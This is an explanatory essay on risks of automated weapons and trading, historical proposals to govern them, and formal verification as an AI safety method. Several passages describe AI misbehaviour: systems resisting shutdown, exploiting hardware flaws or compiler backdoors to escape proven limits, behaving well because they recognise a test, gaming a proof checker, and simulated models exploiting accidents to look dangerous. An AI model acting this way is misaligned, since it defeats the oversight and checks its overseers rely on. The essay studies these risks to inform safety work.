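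False alarms were bound to be common compared with real attacks. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during the invasion, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The radars of the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Suppose there were two million such observations and the computer mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile in only one of every 100,000. There would be 20 false alarms and nine real ones. About 69% of the alarms would be false, even though the computer was right about friendly aircraft 99.999% of the time. A crew could understandably make the mistake of trusting an alarm because of that accuracy.

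Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in a 2024 study of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft, and some received suggestions from either a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers examined whether the suggestions changed people's answers and how this varied with their knowledge of AI. People with the least knowledge were slightly inclined to distrust the AI. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

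If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could replace suspicion with misplaced confidence. But the participants were members of the public at a screen, with no commander, fatigue or incoming missile. The experiment is better evidence of an uneven relationship between knowledge and trust than of how often a Patriot crew would accept bad advice.

People can also make mistakes by disbelieving a machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses this case and the Patriot shootdowns to argue that software development and procurement contribute to accidents that officials tend to blame on crews. A display that clearly shows when an aircraft is climbing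 may help more than warning crews to be sceptical.

Supervising a language model is even harder, because people can't inspect its reasons as easily as a radar track. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that this problem is growing with frontier models. Eckersley's advice is stricter than requiring a human in the loop, because he recommended that armies also avoid automation in which people nominally decide but in effect follow an algorithm's recommendation. This would rule out the advisory systems in the NDU Press story.

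### Slower replies

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has proposed adapting the stock market's circuit breakers to military AI. Each army could build a delay into its own systems. In the border example, if both sides waited a minute before each reply, the batteries would fire 26 rockets in the first two minutes instead of 475. If only one side waited and the other still replied in ten seconds, they would fire at most 44. So one army can get most of the benefit without an agreement, which makes this restraint easier than slowing down alone in a race to build AI.

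The delay should apply to retaliation but not to interception. A battery that shoots down incoming rockets does not have to wait while an officer decides whether to strike back. This separation works well when a force can survive the first blow, but badly when commanders fear they will lose the weapons they need for a reply if they wait. It also works badly in cyber conflict, where blocking an attack may mean disabling the computer it came from. Interception can also do harm, as the Tornado case shows. The crew that fired had a minute to decide, and the computer might have corrected itself if they had used a little more of that time.

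### Limits on ammunition, area and time

An army can also limit in advance how much damage a system may do without new orders. If each battery in the example could fire only 50 rockets before an officer authorised more, the exchange would end within about a minute, after at most 100 rockets. Limits on area and duration work similarly. A drone that may attack only inside a marked zone for 20 minutes can still do great harm there, but it cannot attack anything outside the zone or continue after the time runs out.

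The limit has to cover the whole force. In a passage of *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* quoted by Gizmodo, Scharre (2016) warned that a faulty weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and that every weapon of the same type might fail at once. If a hundred batteries failed together, a limit of 50 rockets each would still let them fire 5,000. Commanders will also resist low limits, because a real attack could use up the allowance, and an enemy who knew the figure could use it up with cheap decoys. Even so, this remedy suits the fastest exchanges best, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the problem.

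### Hotlines and advance agreements

A telephone call cannot stop a two-minute exchange, but it may prevent another if the side whose radar failed admits the mistake and the other side believes it. Payne's simulation suggests why the other side might not. When an accident made a model's action more aggressive than the one it had chosen, only that model was told. GPT-5.2 and Gemini both treated their own accidents as a chance to benefit from looking dangerous. A government might do the same, so its rival would have reason to doubt even an honest explanation. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 will help more if each side can back its explanations with records that the other can check.

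Eckersley wanted armed forces to talk before deploying their systems, to look for feedback loops and agree on constraints that would prevent them. Rivals could do this without exchanging software. For example, they could agree that a lone drone crossing a border should trigger a warning and never an automatic strike. Each side would learn something about how far it could push the other, so governments will probably keep some of their thresholds secret. The agreement could still cover the encounters most likely to happen by accident.

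### Training people to disagree

In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Petrov had minutes to think and a reason for doubt that did not come from the warning system. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute and much less information. Telling a crew to question the computer does little to help if they have no second source of information.

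Training can still help if it includes plenty of false alarms, which the Patriot crew's training had neglected. But sceptical operators will sometimes dismiss a real attack. In the earlier calculation, with 20 false alarms and nine real missiles, a crew that learned to reject half the false alarms would save ten friendly aircraft. If it also wrongly rejected one real alarm, one missile would get through. Most commanders would probably accept that trade-off if the missile carried a conventional warhead and was heading for empty desert, but not if it might carry nerve gas and was heading for a city.

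## What did the early ethical and governance work propose?

In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might be too slow to correct their own machines. Later, some critics opposed particular weapons programmes, and others proposed treaties, moral rules for machines or an end to some kinds of research.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) accepted that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but thought they might do so only long after it had finished its task. His example was IBM's draughts program, which after 10 to 20 hours of practice could beat the man who had written it, using tactics nobody had foreseen.

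An off-switch is little help to a supervisor in that position. Wiener compared the supervisor to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls because he can't sense his body's position. Knight Capital's staff were in a similar position during the runaway trading of 2012.

Wiener applied the argument to war and business. He thought armies might well use learning machines to decide when to launch missiles. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because humanity would not survive enough of them, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while the country was destroyed. Similarly, a bottle factory set to maximise production could bankrupt its owner by making bottles he could not sell, and he might realise only six months too late that he should have stopped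 it.

Wiener wanted people's understanding of a machine to develop as fast as its performance, and anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt to be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire. He did not call for a ban, and he gave no method for achieving either aim. He was stricter in his own conduct, publicly refusing in 1947 to give a missile researcher a copy of his wartime work. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes his later decision to adopt "a position of the greatest publicity" about the dangers.

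Arthur Samuel, who had written the draughts program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will", in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, or are "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

Wiener assumes only a fast machine with a badly chosen purpose, so Samuel's reply is a good answer to people who expect machines to rebel, but not to Wiener. The "subsidiary intentions" Samuel describes could still cause harm. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, would resist being unplugged even though it has no will.

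Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and Samuel (1981), in draft comments on an older paper by Wiener, judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". Computers had done a great deal of good by then, but that was weak evidence about the danger Wiener had described, because people still made the decision to launch nuclear missiles.

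### The case against Strategic Computing

Wiener's paper led to no rule, and in the 1980s the American military began paying for the kind of machines he had worried about. In October 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, published a plan for a five-year, $600 million programme called Strategic Computing. The first three applications were to be an autonomous vehicle, an assistant for pilots, and a system to help manage a naval battle. DARPA also asked readers to imagine completely autonomous vehicles on attack missions.

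Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman responded to DARPA on behalf of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an American campaign group, in an article reprinted by Computers and People (1985). They thought DARPA's reasoning was circular. Faster battles make armies rely on computers, but the computers of the time could not handle the unpredictability of war, so armies had to fall back on people. People could not keep up either, so DARPA proposed more powerful computers. They argued that in some situations neither people nor computers can decide reliably, and that promising otherwise gives everyone a false sense of security.

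They pointed to false alarms in the American missile warning system, set off by a moonrise, a flock of geese, a failed chip and a training tape that an operator had loaded onto the wrong drive. People with common sense had always had time to recognise the mistake. In its plan, however, DARPA expected "almost complete reliance" on automated systems in a defence against nuclear missiles.

Officials did little to calm the critics. At a Senate hearing in April 1984, Senator Joe Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake that provoked a Soviet attack. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, answered that "we might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake". Biden said the answer had convinced him that Cooper should not be running the programme.

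The three CPSR authors wanted to keep automated decisions out of critical military situations, but they did not object to AI research or military projects as such. Part of their argument is out of date, because it relied on AI programs having less common sense than a small child, which is no longer a fair description. Their point about unanticipated events holds up better. Today's language models know far more about the world, but they still give contradictory answers to the same question about a nuclear crisis.

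The programme went ahead, changed direction, and had spent about $1 billion by 1993. *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says that calling the programme a failure is misleading because its aims were so varied. The programme did not produce the autonomous attack vehicles that DARPA had asked readers to imagine.

### Why Parnas resigned

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, often called "Star Wars", was a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. The program's office asked nine scientists to advise on the computing, for pay of $1,000 a day according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). One of them, the software engineer David Parnas, resigned on June 28, 1985. He had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft and did not oppose military work.

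Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, begins by contrasting software with older engineering. A slightly heavier load makes a bridge bend slightly more, so an engineer can test a few loads and trust the mathematics for the rest. A program can behave correctly in one case and fail completely in the next, and testing every case is usually impractical. A program with 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30, and checking a billion every second would take 40 trillion years.

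Programmers therefore make software reliable by using it and correcting it. Parnas recalled debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. A missile defence would rule this out for several reasons:

- The enemy could change its warheads and decoys on the day of the attack, so the programmers would not know what the software had to recognise.
- Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before a nuclear war.
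- The war would be too short for people to step in or repair the program.
- Enemy action would destroy some of the computers and communications, and nobody could predict which ones.

He did not expect AI to help. He wrote that its programmers built up rules by trial and error and that "one never knows when the program will fail". He did not expect mathematical proof to help either, because the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and a proof is no use if the specification is wrong.

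Parnas also wrote that all the members of his panel stood to profit if the programme continued. Some colleagues privately agreed that the software was impossible but wanted to carry on because the budget might pay for good research. Parnas questioned whether that was honest towards the public, and proposed that people outside the Pentagon review how it chose its research.

*Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that other panel members thought the consultant had given up too soon, since their job was to find problems and try to solve them. In a draft letter, John McCarthy (1985), one of the founders of AI research, compared the 6 to 10 million instructions estimated for the missile defence with an AT&T telephone program of 50 million lines, which had worked from the day it was switched on. He thought that programmers could prove parts of the defence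 software correct and test the rest in simulated battles harsher than a real one.

McCarthy was right that size alone doesn't make a program unreliable. But a missile defence, unlike a telephone network, has to deal with an enemy who may disguise its weapons or attack the system itself, and a simulated battle contains only the tricks its designers thought of. AT&T's network also later suffered a major failure. In January 1990 a fault in new software crashed switches across its long-distance network, because each switch that recovered sent messages that crashed its neighbours. About half of all calls failed for nine hours while engineers looked for the cause. During a missile attack they would have had less than an hour to find it.

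Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* that Parnas repeated his argument to a congressional committee that December, warning of "catastrophic" failure. Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that the United States never built the system. Its cost and the end of the Cold War also counted against it, so this does not prove Parnas right. But his reasons explain why people can have more trust in smaller defences. Israel, for example, has used Iron Dome against thousands of real rockets since 2011, and its engineers can correct the software between attacks.

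### Farmer and Belin on war machines that reproduce

The physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin (1990) predicted in *Artificial Life* that machines or programs able to reproduce and evolve would appear within fifty to a hundred years. They considered this unavoidable because of "the economic incentives". One of their examples was a NASA study of mining machines that would copy themselves on the moon, so that 100 tons of equipment could grow into an industry.

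Farmer and Belin feared military uses of artificial life most. Governments had found it hard to agree to dismantle nuclear weapons they already had. With self-reproducing war machines, even an agreement might come too late, because the machines could be "literally out of our control". Farmer and Belin therefore wanted treaties to suppress military uses before anyone built such machines. They opposed a general ban on artificial life, which they hoped might become humanity's most beautiful creation.

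A treaty limited to weapons would leave a gap, because companies could still develop mining machines that copy themselves, and self-copying is the difficult part of building a weapon that does the same. Governments never negotiated such a treaty. Farmer soon responded to economic incentives too, co-founding Prediction Company in 1991, which used computer forecasts to trade in financial markets.

### Joy's call to give up some research

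Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, did want to stop the civilian research. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which builds things from individual molecules. Making a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and large factories, but Joy feared that the new technologies would need little more than knowledge. That would put "accidents and abuses" within reach of small groups, as he is quoted in a press report republished by IATP. Their products might also copy themselves, so one mistake could spread.

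Joy blamed commerce more directly than any of his predecessors. He observed that corporations were developing these technologies under strong financial incentives and competitive pressure, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop pursuing the most dangerous kinds of knowledge. Inspectors would check that laboratories complied, and scientists would swear an oath, like the one doctors take, to refuse dangerous work.

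His precedent was the ban on biological weapons. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and an international treaty followed in 1972. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme. Commercial research would be harder to police than a government weapons programme, because far more people do it and companies have trade secrets to protect.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, agreed with him about many of the dangers. Kurzweil (2000) argued that the technologies were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight. He expected a broad ban to drive the work underground and leave responsible scientists unable to develop defences. He was willing to give up some narrower technologies, such as tiny machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, a philosopher's reply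 to Joy, also called his proposal unrealistic.

No government adopted relinquishment, and the United States began a national programme to promote nanotechnology that same year. Kurzweil's narrower version was easier to carry out because inspectors can recognise a self-replicating machine more easily than a dangerous line of thought.

### Teaching machines right from wrong

The next proposals accepted that autonomous machines were coming and tried to improve their behaviour. In *Moral Machines* (2009), the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen wanted engineers to give these machines some ability to make moral decisions. Early on, they imagine a hot day in July 2012, with oil at nearly $300 a barrel. A bank's trading program calculates that it can make money by telling a quarter of its customers to buy oil futures while it sells to the others. The price climbs, and the software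 that runs New Jersey's power grid shifts towards coal, which is cheaper. A coal-fired generator then explodes, and half the East Coast loses power.

Airport security software then treats the blackout as possible terrorism. The alarm spreads, and robotic machine guns on the Mexican border switch to a mode that lets them fire without human approval. One of them kills three Americans in a car. The story links speculation to armed machines only indirectly, because the shooting also depends on the heat, the explosion and the mistaken alarm. This sequence is very unlikely, but many others are possible wherever such systems react to one another.

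Wallach and Allen distinguish two kinds of machine morality. In the simpler kind, designers foresee the situations a machine will face and build in the right responses. In the more advanced kind, the machine must identify what is morally important and act on it. It might do this by following principles (top-down), learning as a child does (bottom-up), or combining the two. Developers now do something similar when they train a language model on written principles.

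Such moral training could have helped the bank's program, because playing some customers against others is plainly unethical. It would not have changed the grid controller's choice of coal, which was not wrong. Moral training for each machine can therefore prevent a dishonest plan, but not harm from the interaction of machines that each act ethically.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that machine ethics was the wrong approach. Because people disagree about ethics, he wanted developers to work on safety engineering instead. Omohundro's plan to start with limited, provably safe systems is closer to this view than to machine ethics.

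### Could robots fight more ethically than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, a robotics researcher at Georgia Tech, thought that autonomous robots could behave more ethically than human soldiers in some situations. His research for the US Army, which he developed into a book in 2009, starts from the conduct of human soldiers. In a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. About 10% admitted mistreating civilians or unnecessarily damaging their property. A robot feels no anger or desire for revenge. It also has less reason to shoot first, because losing a robot matters less than losing a soldier.

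Arkin designed a program called an ethical governor to control a robot's weapons. The robot may fire only if its orders require an attack on the target and no law of war or rule of engagement forbids it. The governor then looks for a combination of weapon and position that keeps the expected harm to civilians within the permitted limit. If it finds none, the robot does not fire. A second program compares the actual damage with the damage forecast. Each unexpected harm adds to a number that Arkin calls guilt, and as the number rises the robot loses the use of its weapons.

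In one simulated test, Arkin's governor stopped a drone from attacking enemy fighters who had gathered in a cemetery. The simulation supplied the identity of both the fighters and the place. Noel Sharkey, a robotics researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued that supplying those facts is the hard part. International law defines a civilian as somebody who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer nothing to measure. Fighters often wear no uniform, and a robot's sensors can't distinguish a frightened person from a hostile one. The governor also needs a formula for how many civilian deaths a military advantage can justify, and no one has one.

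In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it could behave unpredictably. Its commander did not order the attack and could not have foreseen it, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone who can fairly take the blame for such a killing, so armies should not use these weapons.

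Arkin's design has a person formally accept responsibility before a mission. A court would then know whom to question, but the person would have no more control over the attack than before. Sparrow's argument would forbid robots even if they killed half as many civilians as soldiers do, and the families of the people spared might not agree that having someone to blame matters so much.

The comparison also depends on how often governments would use the robots. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill someone in 4 of every 100 attacks and robots in only 2. If a government orders 300 attacks instead of 100 because it risks none of its own soldiers, wrongful killings rise from 4 to 6. Arkin's survey was good evidence that soldiers sometimes behave badly. He had no comparable data on robots, and he did not claim that existing ones could meet his standard. By 2013 he supported a moratorium until robots could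 meet it, though he still opposed a permanent ban.

### A campaign and a set of principles

Sharkey and Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in September 2009 with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Peter Asaro. They worried that robots would make wars easier to start and harder to fight lawfully. They asked governments to discuss a ban on developing, deploying or using armed autonomous systems, on the principle that machines should not decide to kill people. They also wanted to limit remotely controlled weapons, including how far they could travel, and to keep nuclear weapons off all uncrewed vehicles. The committee later helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which led to talks at the United Nations.

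British experts were more accommodating of military robots. In September 2010, two public research councils brought them together to write principles for robotics, partly to replace Isaac Asimov's science-fiction laws, which treat robots as moral agents. Under the first principle, designers should not make robots solely or primarily to kill or harm people, "except in the interests of national security". The others make people responsible for a robot's compliance with the law, require safe and secure design, forbid deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users, and require that the public be able to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

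The exception removes most of the restraint on armed forces. A company could sell an armed robot to the Ministry of Defence but not to a private security firm. The words "solely or primarily" create a second gap, since someone can attach explosives to a drone designed for photography. The principles had no legal force, and they covered only robots, not software such as a trading program that caused a market crash.

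### What each proposal would restrict

| Proposal | Stage it would restrict | Treatment of financial motives |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener | Design and use | The bottle factory, as an example |
| CPSR's article | Deployment of automated decisions in critical military situations | Researchers exaggerate to win funding |
| Parnas | Development of one missile defence | Advisers stand to profit, so outsiders should review research |
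| Farmer and Belin | Development and use of military artificial life | Economic incentives make artificial life unavoidable |
| Joy | Research | Companies compete to develop dangerous technologies |
| Wallach and Allen | Design | A dishonest trading program, in the imagined disaster |
| Arkin | Design and use | None |
| Sparrow | Use | None |
| Robot Arms Control committee | Development, deployment and use | None |
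| British principles | Design, with an exception for national security | Ban on exploiting vulnerable users |

Restrictions on research act earliest, but they stop useful work and are very hard to check. Design rules do less harm to society, but an owner can remove a software limit after an inspection. Rules about use leave the machine available to a government that decides to break them. The choice of which stage to regulate therefore depends partly on how far the people being regulated can be trusted. Arkin's governor would suit an army that wants to obey the law, while Joy and the arms control committee were trying to deal with people who might not.

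Most of the proposals also barely address rivals. An army or company that follows Wiener's advice when its rivals do not may lose to them. Farmer and Belin's treaties, Joy's inspections and the committee's arms control would apply to competitors as well, which makes them harder to achieve but better suited to a race.

Several authors noticed the financial pressure, but few proposed ways to reduce it. Joy treated profit as a cause of the danger, as did Farmer and Belin, but all three proposed restricting scientists and armies rather than changing what investors could earn. Parnas came closest to a remedy by proposing outside review, which takes the decision away from people who gain when a project continues. None of them considered speculators who profit because no one controls a machine, as the buyers of an AI agent's token may do.

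## Can such systems be proved safe before they are released?

Parnas argued in 1985 that mathematical proof worked only for short programs and could not correct a wrong specification. AI has since made long proofs far easier to produce, but someone still has to decide what to prove.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, as modelled, satisfies a stated property. Omohundro based his Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy, a plan for building powerful systems safely, on formal verification.

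### The scaffolding strategy

A half-built stone arch falls down, so ancient builders laid the stones over a wooden form and took the wood away once the arch could stand. Omohundro proposed using limited AI systems in the same way, to support the construction of stronger ones. Omohundro (2011), in *Design Principles for Safe AGI*, set out the stages:

1. Engineers write a mathematical model of the computer, its operating system and its machine language.
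2. They build a first system, S1, on ordinary hardware. They prove that it will run only on specified machines, use only specified resources, shut down reliably in specified conditions and improve itself only in specified ways. They also prove that no computation it starts can break these rules.
3. They use S1 to design hardware that is easier to model, and a second system, S2, with fewer limits but stronger proofs. S1 also helps them work out what people value and how to protect the world from dangerous systems.
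4. They use S2 to design S3, and so on.

The first limits are meant to counteract the instrumental drives. For example, a drive to acquire resources can do little harm if the system can't obtain more of them. As a fallback, the system shuts itself down if anything in its surroundings leaves a narrow expected range.

The first system, S1, has to be weak enough to constrain but capable enough to help design the next, S2. Mistakes can also carry over from one stage to the next. If each stage has a 2% chance of an unnoticed error in the model or the specification, ten stages have an 18% chance of at least one.

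### A proof about a budget

Suppose a trading program is allowed to spend at most £30,000. It keeps a running total of its spending, *t*, which starts at 0. Before buying something at price *p*, it checks whether *t* + *p* is at most 30,000. If so, it adds *p* to *t* and pays. Otherwise it does nothing.

The property to prove is that the total, *t*, never exceeds 30,000. This is true at the start. The total changes only when the program buys something, and it buys only if the new total would be within the limit. So if the property holds before a step, it holds after it, and therefore after any number of steps. This argument covers every possible sequence of purchases, including any that an opponent might choose, while a tester who tried a million sequences would still have checked only some of them.

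The proof treats *t* as an ordinary whole number, with no limit on its size. Suppose the real machine stores it in 16 bits, which can hold only numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. A sum that is too large wraps round to the bottom of that range. The program has spent £20,000 of its £30,000 budget and checks whether it can make a £15,000 purchase. The true sum is 35,000, but the machine gets 35,000 − 65,536, or −30,536. That is less than 30,000, so the program pays. It is now £5,000 over budget, but its records show £60,536 still to spend. The proof is valid, but only for a machine that can store whole numbers of any size. The Ariane 5 rocket exploded because of a similar 16-bit error.

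If the engineers add 16-bit arithmetic to the model, the proof fails and they discover the problem. But the model may leave out something else. For example, two copies of the program might share one total, and both might read £20,000 before either records its own £8,000 purchase, which would bring the spending to £36,000. The property also doesn't restrict what the program buys, so the program could spend £30,000 on stolen passwords without violating it.

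### Systems that look for the gap

A cosmic ray can change a single bit of memory, which could lower a program's recorded spending from £20,000 to £3,616 and let it spend another £26,384. Omohundro therefore accepted that engineers can only limit the probability of failure in a physical system. They can do this by duplicating parts. The Univac I, an early computer, did every calculation on two arithmetic units and compared the results. If each unit has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in a trillion.

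Omohundro warned that a system with a reason to escape would try to push its hardware into states that the hardware model used in a safety proof describes wrongly. His example was a program that used traces left in the processor's cache to extract a secret key from a supposedly separate program on the same machine. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program can also change bits in memory it has no permission to use, by rapidly and repeatedly reading neighbouring rows.

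He therefore wanted both a proof that the constraint holds and a goal that gives the system no reason to break it. The goal alone would not be enough, because the system might interpret the constraint differently from its designers.

The programming tools may also be untrustworthy. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler (a program that translates source code for the machine) that secretly adds a back door to Unix. The compiler also adds the code that does this to new copies of itself, so neither reading the source code nor proving things about it would reveal the back door. Omohundro proposed starting from a proof checker short enough for people to check by hand, then using it to establish trust in everything else.

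None of this restrains a harmful system that somebody else built. Omohundro compared such systems to forest fires, which are easy to put out early and very hard to contain later. He thought a weaker system might survive a long conflict with a stronger one, so enforcers would need some multiple of its resources, but he did not know what multiple. If they need three times as much, they can be confident of winning only while harmful systems hold less than a quarter of the combined resources. If they need ten times as much, the limit is about 9%.

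Early detection might require "pervasive surveillance". Omohundro hoped that future monitors could be proved to report only precisely specified dangers and keep everything else private. But whoever wrote the list of dangers would have great power over everyone else, and proving that the monitor follows the list would not make the list fair.

### Proofs for chips, drones and the world around them

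Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) extended the idea to hardware. Every program would carry a proof that it obeys certain rules, and powerful chips would not run a program without one. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it can be extremely hard, and they cite a checker with only 300 lines of code. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the program and the proof, as long as people controlled the rules and the checker. Chips could also need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep working, so a regulator could shut down an AI system by withholding them.

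Tegmark and Omohundro expected the final programs to be ordinary code, because neural networks are too messy to verify easily. Researchers would use AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gave what he called a toy example. An automated method turned a small network that had learned to add into a short program, and the researchers proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a popular software-testing tool, argued in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully.

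*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Omohundro, proposed a broader approach that also allows guarantees about probability. The approach has three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's actions. A safety specification states which results are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it won't, assuming the world model is right. For example, the world model might describe how a drone moves in wind, and the specification might require that the drone's chance of leaving a test range be below one in a million.

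Proving a system safe would have a large advantage over testing it. An AI model may behave well because it recognises a test, which is a concern with Claude Mythos 5.2. A valid proof covers every input in its formal model of the system, so the system could not pass by recognising a test.

The guarantee weakens over time if the world model is uncertain. Suppose the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. A system proved safe for *n* steps then stays safe with probability at least

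(1 − ε)^*n*

If a controller makes one decision a second and ε is one in a million, the guaranteed chance of safety is 91.7% for a day but only 7.5% for 30 days. The true chance may be much higher, because an error in the model does not always cause harm, but the proof does not establish that.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" is vague and that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. They suggest using simpler substitutes for harm where possible. Their scale of specifications runs from none to a complete account of everything people might want, with hand-written rules for limited properties, such as the budget rule, near the middle.

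In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that these substitutes will not cover the most serious threats. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and any model of the physical world is only approximate. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, which could rule out certain bugs but not a faulty transistor or a bad landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

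Safety is even harder to prove in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA synthesis machines to require a proof of safety before operating. Dickson replies that proving a new virus harmless would mean simulating years of its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds said the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

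A commenter on Dickson's essay called this a straw man, because the proposals include narrower guarantees, such as a proof that a machine cannot make certain known pathogens. Engineers can state that property by listing the forbidden sequences, but the machine could still make a dangerous virus that nobody had listed.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that someone would still have to show that the world model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI that could carry out complicated plans against humanity would need to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. The first answer is fair, but the second is weaker because an attacker has to predict only the results of its own plan, while a safety proof must cover every plan an attacker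 might try.

An engineer can prove that a weapon never fires unless its recognition software gives a target a score above 0.99. That does not prove that the target is a soldier, and nobody has a formula for telling a soldier from a civilian. Other requirements can be stated exactly, such as a rule that a battery must fire no more than 50 rockets without new orders. This limit can hold whatever the enemy does, so proving it requires no model of the enemy's software. Proving that two opposing batteries will never escalate a false alarm would require information about both batteries.

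### What the proofs of 2026 changed

Proofs about software used to take a huge amount of work. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. Mathematicians also faced this problem. In a 2024 Lean Zulip discussion, one participant called it hopeless for people to write a computer-checkable proof of the classification of finite simple groups, because the existing proof was so long.

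AI has quickly cut the time it takes to write formal proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof of the theorem in 11 days, a job people had expected to take years. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs that a computer can check.

AI can also prove properties of useful software. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, reported that a general-purpose AI had rewritten zlib, a file compression library, and proved the new version correct. He noted that nobody had expected this to be possible yet. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), the project took about 660 sessions with Claude over two months. The main theorem proved is that compressing any input under 1 GiB and then decompressing it returns the original exactly.

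These results greatly weaken the objection that proofs are too long or expensive, but they do less to solve the problem of knowing what to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is a whole number above 2. Mathematicians could state it exactly for more than 350 years before they could prove it. Nobody has a comparably exact statement of what it means for a weapon to be safe. Even the compression theorem doesn't require the program to make files smaller, so a program that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

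The library's remaining bugs came from such omissions. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs, which found no memory errors in the application code but did find two bugs outside the proofs. One could make the program stop working, and nobody had written a specification to exclude it. The other was in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof assumed to be correct. The budget example has the same two weaknesses because it doesn't restrict what the program buys and may describe the machine wrongly.

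The proof checker can fail too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, now fixed, that made Lean appear to accept a bogus short proof of the theorem. A mathematician has little reason to exploit such a bug, but an AI trained to get its programs approved might find exploiting one easier than writing a safe program. Lean (2026) lists several independently written checkers. Requiring all of them to accept a proof would help, unless they shared a mistake.

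### Would an army or a trader accept the limits?

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is testing to what extent AI systems can be proved safe. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024, with the aim of building agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". In *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Ammann writes that timely international agreement has become less likely. The agency moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also cancelled a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, where engineers can often state exactly what they want to prevent.

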